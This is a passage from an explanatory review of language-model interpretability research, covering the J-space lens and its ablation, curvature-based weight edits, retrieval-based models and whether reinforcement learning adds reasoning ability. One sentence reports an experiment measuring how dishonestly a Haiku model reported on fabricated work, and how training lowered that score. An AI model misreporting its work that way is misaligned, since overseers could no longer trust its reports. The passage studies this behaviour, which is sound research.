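Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. For example, if an activation has 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest unchanged. After this swap at every position, Sonnet answered "6".

On 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

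These swaps show that the J-space affects the answer, but not that it matters more than the rest of the activation. To compare the two fairly, the researchers built representations of intermediate concepts without using the lens. For "China", for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each representation into its J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time on 90 questions.

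| Part swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space, most of its effect disappeared. The small part of the representation therefore produced most of the effect.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions that have large effects on the output. However, the "ant" vector makes the model say "ant", not "6". To produce "6", later layers have to use the new concept. The same replacement of "France" with "China" also gave "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia", depending on whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent.

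Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps succeeded only at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or in a form that the lens can't read.

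A longer calculation also suggests that part of the computation happens outside the J-space. While Opus 4.5 solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there. The J-space may serve more to pass results between steps than to carry out the reasoning.

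### One piece of information, two uses

If the J-space holds results for flexible use, editing it should affect some uses of a piece of information but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. When asked which language the passage was in, Sonnet answered French. Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the pre-euro currency changed from the peseta to the franc. But Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were nearly the same across eight passages.

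"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks. As with probing, then, finding a concept there doesn't prove that the model is using it.

The continuation task may be too easy a test, though, because the edit covered only the question and left the passage full of Spanish words for the model to imitate. A second experiment, on line lengths, avoids this problem. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet did this with no numbers in the J-space, and an edit that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break.

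When the researchers asked Sonnet how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the edit changed the answer from F to S. Every task depended on the line's length, but Sonnet used the J-space only to report the number or do something unusual with it.

### Removing the J-space

Each swap changes only one concept. To damage the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and set the activation's component along each one to zero. They did not remove the vector for any token among the ten most likely next tokens in an undamaged run, because doing so might only have stopped the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

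Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet's accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ablation changed most predictions much less on documents resembling pretraining data. The researchers then tested Sonnet on 14 tasks, counting the maths problems as two because Sonnet solved them both with and without written steps.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable |
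| Scores well below those of an undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | School maths problems |

The maths result indicates that the ablation mainly impairs silent reasoning rather than all reasoning. A model that writes out its steps is still reasoning, but it can read its intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in its activations.

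The maths result also counts against the idea that the ablation simply hurts hard tasks more. The undamaged model found the two-step questions easy, and a written solution to a maths problem has more steps in which to go wrong. If the ablation made every step somewhat less reliable, the written solutions should have suffered badly. (Each written step may still be easier than a silent one.)

However, the tasks that ablation disrupts are not always the ones that require reasoning. Ablation ruined performance on trivia questions, which mostly test recall, but performance survived on some multiple-choice questions that require working something out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result.

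The ablation may instead impair the production of new content in general, including the results of reasoning. This would explain the table about as well. In all five tasks where performance held up, the answer is either in the prompt or one of a few fixed labels, while the seven where it fell sharply require the model to come up with its own answer. J-lens vectors are directions that make a model say things, and the exception for likely next tokens doesn't protect words that the model will need several tokens later. The swaps show that intermediate results matter too, but not how much of the damage in the table comes from losing them. Asking the two-step questions in multiple-choice form would help distinguish these explanations.

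In separate experiments on how models describe experiences, removing more than ten vectors or ablating later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its answers changed in any other way. Ablation therefore separates reasoning from fluency only at some strengths, and perhaps only in larger models. Removing ten vectors when about 25 are active also deletes only part of the J-space, although Anthropic describes the ablation as deleting it entirely.

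Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the J-space by switching off attention heads that are especially good at copying its contents from one position to another. They switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads in the middle layers, then told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations and asked what it was. The model named the planted concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent before the heads were switched off. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. The model therefore lost much of its ability to report planted concepts with little damage to prediction, but the experiment did not test whether it could still reason.

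### The J-space before tuning

Sonnet 4.5 has had extensive behavioural tuning, which might have created the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied the lens to a tuned model and its base model. They found a J-space in both and concluded that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce one.

Tuning did change what the J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the tuned model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels", just as it did for a safe dose. In ten prompts about hazards, the base model typically represented danger only once it was writing the assistant's reply. During the user's message, it represented what the text described, while the tuned model already represented the assistant's reaction.

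In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. The concept appeared in both models' J-space anyway. The word "damn" then appeared in 82 per cent of trials with the tuned model and 30 per cent with the base model. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of the model monitoring itself, but acknowledge that it could also be a reaction to the instruction.

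The evidence is less complete for the base model than for Sonnet. The researchers call the base model's J-space "load-bearing", but in the comparisons they describe, they read its contents without editing them, and some comparisons used fewer than a dozen prompts. They also don't know when the J-space appears during pretraining. Repeating the spider swap and the ablation on a base model would show whether training on prediction alone produces a J-space that the model reasons with, or only one that researchers can read with the lens.

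### Two kinds of computation, both for prediction

The "8" in the spider example is a next token, like "Austin" in the Dallas example, and the model predicts it by working out "spider". So these results don't show that the J-space does the reasoning and the rest of the network does the predicting.

The ablation also damaged prediction in ordinary documents, at the positions where the prediction depended on an inference. In one passage that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the model had to infer a botanist's nationality from the name of a species. Without the J-space, it wrote a plausible but generic continuation. Such errors would barely show up in the average loss.

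Reasoning can also happen outside the J-space, such as when a model counts characters to decide where a line should end or adds 4 and 17 on the way to a longer answer. Both count as reasoning under the definition used here because the model uses an intermediate result that its input doesn't state.

The split therefore seems to be between flexible and routine computation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context requires, and bypasses it when the operation is automatic. They say they can't predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as independent of the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. To learn something about the network from the claim, we would need another way to tell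 which tasks are automatic.

Next-token prediction may also explain why the J-space consists of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient for its intermediate results to have a similar format. If so, flexible reasoning depends on the prediction objective, even though damage can impair that reasoning while fluent writing continues. An experiment on Haiku 4.5 supports this connection. The researchers trained the model to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, which indicates that training on written responses had changed the model's internal computation.

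However, the lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". The researchers built another lens for about 12,700 common words of any length. With it they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the original lens can't do. Some of the abilities that survived the ablation may therefore depend on flexible reasoning with concepts that the original lens missed.

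### Checks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers devised the lens, chose most of the tests and ran them on their own company's models, whose weights are not public. They did release their code, their prompts and a demonstration on open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but a partial replication on one model can't establish that others would show the same pattern of spared and impaired tasks.

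Dehaene and Naccache agree that the ablation selectively impairs flexible reasoning, and they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They are not entirely independent, since the project tests an analogue of the workspace theory they helped develop, and they discussed the work repeatedly with one of the researchers before publication.

Dehaene and Naccache's objections led to useful tests. They doubted that 25 concepts could fit in a workspace, since human working memory holds three or four. When the researchers gave the model lists of unrelated words, they found only one or two in the J-space at any one layer and about six across all layers. Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented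 the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through, the network settled on one country or the other. Measuring this didn't require the lens, so the boundary where the J-space begins is probably a real feature of the network.

### Is the dissociation double?

The J-space ablation is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require damage that ruins fluency but leaves reasoning intact, which Gurnee and colleagues do not report.

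When the researchers told Sonnet to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" became more active in the J-space, but the model's representation of the code's language outside the J-space barely changed. A sentence that was actually in the past tense had the opposite effect. It strongly changed the representation of tense outside the J-space, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The two kinds of representation can therefore vary independently, which is useful evidence that they are distinct but doesn't show what would happen if one were missing.

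The results also only partly fit the distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. The ablation preserved the ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, which is a formal skill, but not the ability to answer two-step questions. However, functional competence includes world knowledge, and scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed.

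Work on language-selective units approaches the problem from the other side. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, and looked for units in 18 models that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching off these units caused large deficits on language tasks, while switching off random units did not. To complete a double dissociation, the same damage would have to spare reasoning. (A weight edit based on the curvature of the loss can remove memorised text while sparing some reasoning, but reciting text from memory is not the same as fluency.)

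Whether reasoning can survive damage to language is harder to test in a language model than in a person. Someone with aphasia can point or arrange objects to show that they understand a problem, but a language model has to answer in tokens. If the damage makes its answer unreadable, researchers can't tell from it whether the reasoning survived. The Jacobian lens might help. Researchers could damage the language-selective units, then check whether "spider" still appears in the middle layers and whether replacing it with "ant" still makes "6" more likely than "8".

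## Can reasoning be separated from memorised text and facts?

Ablating the J-space left Claude Sonnet 4.5 able to predict most ordinary text but unable to answer two-step questions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an edit with almost the opposite effect. After the researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, deleted parts of a model's weights, the model could recite very little of the text it had memorised and predicted new text less well, but its scores on logic problems hardly changed.

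### Finding the weights that few texts need

The edit uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d$ raises the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^\top H d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is flat in some direction, a researcher can change the weights in that direction at little cost.

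Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised text curves unusually sharply, because reciting it word for word depends on precise weights. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in 100,000 and zero on the others, while another has a curvature of 1 on every text. Their averages are 0.001 and 1, so the direction that is crucial for one memorised passage looks a thousand times flatter than the one that matters a little for every text.

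The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each weight matrix $W$ separately:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations entering the matrix, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$ split the weight matrix into simple pieces:

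$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The curvature of each piece is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i \mu_j$. It is large when the pattern $v_j$ is common in the input and when changes along $u_i$ strongly affect the loss.

Merullo and colleagues ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only the feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately, in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The method doesn't need a list of memorised texts, although the researchers used one to choose the layers.

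### What the edited model can still do

The table gives the edited model's scores as a share of the original model's.

| Task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit lowered scores much less when the prompt supplied the facts. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the original model scored 78 per cent from memory and 76 per cent with the relevant Wikipedia page. After the edit, it scored 65 per cent from memory and 72 per cent with the page. This contrast between closed-book and open-book questions is convincing because the two tasks were about equally hard for the original model.

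The curvature edit raised perplexity on held-out text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token. But worse prediction alone doesn't explain which skills suffered. BalancedSubnet, an edit trained to suppress specific memorised passages, raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, yet preserved 98 per cent of the TriviaQA score and 90 per cent of the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The curvature edit preserved 83 and 66 per cent respectively.

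The logic results are less impressive than the percentages suggest, because some tasks were too hard for the original model. When it had to keep track of three, five or seven objects as people swapped them, it scored 35, 20 and 15 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the edit couldn't lower those scores much. Two other tasks are more informative. On a task about who is lying, the model scored 82.4 per cent before the edit and 82.8 after. On a task about working out the order of five objects from a list of clues, it scored 40.4 per cent both times, twice the rate for guessing.

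The 106 per cent figure comes from a task on Boolean expressions. In one example, the models had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The original model answered True and the edited model answered False, which Merullo and colleagues present as an improvement in reasoning. However, both models grouped the expression wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The edited model then joined the parts with "and" instead of "or", so it got the right answer by luck.

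### The sheep problem

One GSM8K problem shows the damage to arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the task is to find the total. The original and edited models both wrote the same steps, working out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and that the answer is 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then correctly wrote 260, but the edited model wrote 220.

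The edited model still set up the calculation correctly and got both multiplications right, but it got the final addition wrong. Some failures were less clear-cut, but scores on other tasks show a similar pattern. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, which is 40 per cent of the original score and well below the range in the table. On university-level questions, the maths score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while the computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

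Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic suffers along with memory. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it rarely uses for anything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features, an example of such machinery, work on many different sums, but most text contains no sums. A good adding mechanism could therefore look as flat as a memorised quotation when averaged over ordinary text.

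The edit therefore separates what the model uses on many texts from what it uses on few, which is not quite the same as separating reasoning from memory. The results for facts support this reading. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78 per cent. The edit might impair rarely used forms of logical inference just as much. Testing the edited model on common and unusual inferences of equal difficulty would help to show whether it does.

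The edit shows that a model can get worse at prediction without getting worse at logic. Knowing names, quotations and stock phrases lowers a model's loss, but the model can lose much of that knowledge and still follow clues. A double dissociation would require both kinds of damage in one model, measured with the same tests. The edit and the J-space ablation together resemble one, but they used different models and tasks, and the ablation also ruined performance on trivia. The edited OLMo model also still wrote varied, fluent text, so it had lost recall rather than fluency.

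### A direction for reasoning

Reasoning and recall could also differ in their patterns of activity, even where both use the same weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question in a large exam-style benchmark required, from 0 to 1, and split the questions at 0.5. They then computed a steering direction as the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer. This direction separated reasoning from recall across subjects and languages. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Programming problems, which need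 both abilities, fell near the boundary.

The researchers tested whether the direction affects answers by adding it while a model answered reasoning questions and subtracting it for recall questions. They had chosen the strength using separate validation questions. In the Llama model, adding the direction raised the GSM8K score from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent, and subtracting it raised the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, from 33.4 to 35.6 per cent. The GSM8K gains in the other three base models were between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. Gains on the exam questions that need reasoning varied more, from 0.9 to 15.5 points.

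One of their questions was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed $v$. The Llama model reasoned its way to $v/4$. After the researchers steered it towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency. The question came from a set of 184 on which steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. But the set included only questions the model got wrong before steering, so accuracy couldn't have fallen.

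Their test with GSM-Symbolic is better evidence. This benchmark contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details, so remembering the published solution is less useful. Steering against the reasoning direction reduced scores on these variants more than on GSM8K. This would be expected if the models had memorised parts of GSM8K and could fall back on memory, although the variants may also involve harder arithmetic.

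The direction may represent the type of question rather than the computation used to answer it. Adding it could then work like a hint to calculate instead of guessing. This would also explain why maths and recall fall on opposite sides here, even though Merullo and colleagues' edit harms both. At the end of the sheep question, a model might represent that it needs to work through steps, whether or not it can later add 20, 80 and 160 correctly.

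### Learning procedures and learning facts

Reasoning and recall could also differ in the training texts they depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how the probability of a model's answer would change if a given document $x$ had counted slightly more in pretraining. The formula for this influence uses the same Hessian as before, which the researchers approximated with a variant of K-FAC:

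$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the loss on the model's answer. For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Each reasoning question required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of a step elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the 500 most influential.

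The documents that influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions often showed how to solve the kind of problem being asked. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included a formula or program for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from procedures instead of retrieving answers.

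The researchers acknowledge that the models might have retrieved their answers from rare documents outside the 5 million sampled from the pretraining data. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and multiplying small numbers does not require rare texts. The shared influence also mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, though some of it did seem to come from the format of the written steps.

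These findings are more consistent with the sheep problem than they first appear. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, which consists mostly of setting up the steps. The edited OLMo model could still set up the steps, and retrieving or computing a particular sum may be a different process. But the documents that helped with slopes generally did not help with arithmetic, which is evidence that reasoning is a collection of procedures rather than a single faculty.

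Next-token prediction taught both the procedures and the facts, but from different kinds of text, so developers might be able to teach them separately. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, rule-generated data before ordinary text, to teach them to manipulate information before they can rely on knowing what the words mean. The paper reports improvements on language, code and maths, but the models still learn facts in the usual way afterwards.

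### Models that look facts up

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a more complete separation. He calls the goal a "cognitive core": a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability, and looks up what it doesn't know. Nobody can obtain one just by deleting facts from an existing model, if deleting facts also damages its arithmetic. Several groups have instead tried to keep facts out of the weights during pretraining. (Changing the objective to reward correct answers is another approach, which raises different questions.)

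Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, developed what their group now calls limited-memory language models. They used another language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and put 54.6 million of them in a database. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for instance, the training text contains a request for his date of birth followed by the date. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the loss excludes the tokens of the retrieved facts, so it isn't rewarded for memorising the date. It learns to generate the request and to use the date in the rest of the sentence.

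Their largest model had 382 million parameters. The researchers tested how many of the claims in the biographies it wrote were correct and how often it could complete a factual statement.

| Model | Correct claims in biographies | Completed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited-memory, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Limited-memory, without database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

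Disconnecting the database lowered both scores, but not to zero, so the weights still held some facts. The biographies are weak evidence that the method removed knowledge, because the ordinary model knew so little, but the completed statements are better evidence. The limited-memory models did about as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning, and they describe questions that require several connected lookups as outside their system's scope.

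In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written requests with vectors from inside the model, which can carry more of the context. Their 360-million-parameter model predicted text better than an existing model of the same size that had trained on 40 times as much data. It also scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of short factual questions. This shows that the model can find facts in a large database, but not that it can reason as well as Sonnet.

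DeepSeek's Engram moves less of the knowledge out of the network, but its developers did test reasoning. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a large table of learned vectors to a transformer. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens into addresses in the table, and the network retrieves the vectors stored there. It adds them to the residual stream after multiplying them by a gate:

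$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h^\top k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the normalised residual stream, $k$ is a normalised vector computed from the retrieved entry, $d$ is their dimension, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can suppress an entry that doesn't suit the context. The table is useful for phrases such as "Princess of Wales", which a transformer would otherwise need several layers to piece together.

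The researchers trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens and with the same amount of computation per token. Both were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. One model had a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer.

| Test | Without table | With table |
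|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Reasoning improved more than recall on these tests, though scores on two Chinese-language knowledge exams also rose by 4 to 5 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table frees the early layers from reconstructing familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. In support of this, they found that activations in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it.

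The researchers also switched off the table in the trained model, which then kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. So the network relied on the table for facts, much as the edited OLMo model needed facts in its prompt. The researchers focused on these two kinds of task because the network had never trained without the table, and removing it could disrupt more complicated tasks unpredictably. The test therefore does not show how much reasoning depends on the stored knowledge.

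### Whether reasoning needs facts of its own

One objection to a cognitive core is that reasoning requires knowledge. To name the capital of the country with the black, red and gold flag, a model needs two facts: which country has that flag, and what that country's capital is. A database can supply both, but only if the model already has the general knowledge that countries have flags and capitals. Limited-memory models keep this kind of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues distinguish it from specific details. For example, the weights store the fact that Napoleon had a mother and a birthplace, while the database stores her name and the place.

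This reply works when a question makes clear what to look up. In other problems, most of the difficulty is noticing which fact is relevant. A doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to look it up, however good the library is. A search engine that retrieves diseases by their symptoms would help, but it would then be doing some of the diagnosis. It is also unclear which facts count as encyclopaedic. For example, the sum of 20, 80 and 160 is both a fact that a calculator could supply and a step in the reasoning.

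Engram's results could mean that reasoning works better when a separate component handles memory, or that reasoning depends on quick access to a large memory. It would help to compare two models given the same text, one with its facts in the weights and the other with its facts in a database. If both models were equally accurate on the individual steps of two-step questions, any difference in accuracy on the whole questions would show whether keeping facts outside the weights makes them harder to reason with.

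## Is the ability to reason already in the base model?

Researchers use ablations and weight edits to look for boundaries inside one finished network. They can also compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning (RL). RL clearly makes models more accurate on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only helps it use what it had already learned from next-token prediction more reliably.

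### Counting a success in k attempts

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If every sample has the same chance $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance per sample looks hopeless at $k=1$, but at $k=100$ it scores $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of $k$ samples would include at least one of them:

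$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A large $k$ makes it possible to detect what a model can do only occasionally, which suits base models because they often ramble or ignore the question. But lucky guesses also raise the score. A program that picks blindly among 50 possible answers also has a 2 per cent chance per attempt, so it scores the same 87 per cent at $k=100$. Many of the experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time.

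### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL adds little. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained with RL. The base models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other groups mostly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the average for that set of attempts. Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

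The RL-trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved.

The researchers themselves also trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-style problems, then tested it on new problems of the same kind and on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

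| Model | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 steps of GRPO | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Further training reduced that number, probably because RL concentrates probability on a few successful approaches, so the model stops producing the unusual ones that some problems need. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, recovered only part of the loss.

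These numbers are less one-sided than Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently win at large $k$. With the shorter training, all six RL algorithms they tried scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$, and three were level with it or slightly above on the olympiad problems. The base model already scores 96.2 on MATH500, which leaves little room for improvement. The results are stronger evidence that RL added few solvable problems than that it removed many.

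The same pattern appeared in programming, where luck is much less of a problem because a program has to pass a set of tests. But the starting models in those experiments had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation, so the results can't show what the models had learned from pretraining alone.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, by training on its solutions scored well above its base model at every $k$. Distillation uses next-token prediction, so in these experiments next-token prediction added new abilities, while RL mostly did not.

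### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

Yue and colleagues knew that lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so they read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 school maths problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The same was true for five of six AIME 2024 problems, excluding one unclear case.

One of the AIME solutions that they print as correct shows how difficult this is to judge. In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and everyone owns candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. The problem asks how many own all four. If that number is $X$, then

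$$195+367+562+900-437-2\times234-3X=900$$

and $X=73$. The base model made two false starts, noticed each time that something was wrong, and arrived at this equation. It then added the first four numbers to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and added 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancelled out, and it answered 73. A strict marker would reject this solution, but the model was not guessing either.

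Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that stricter marking changes the result. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had another language model check each chain several times.

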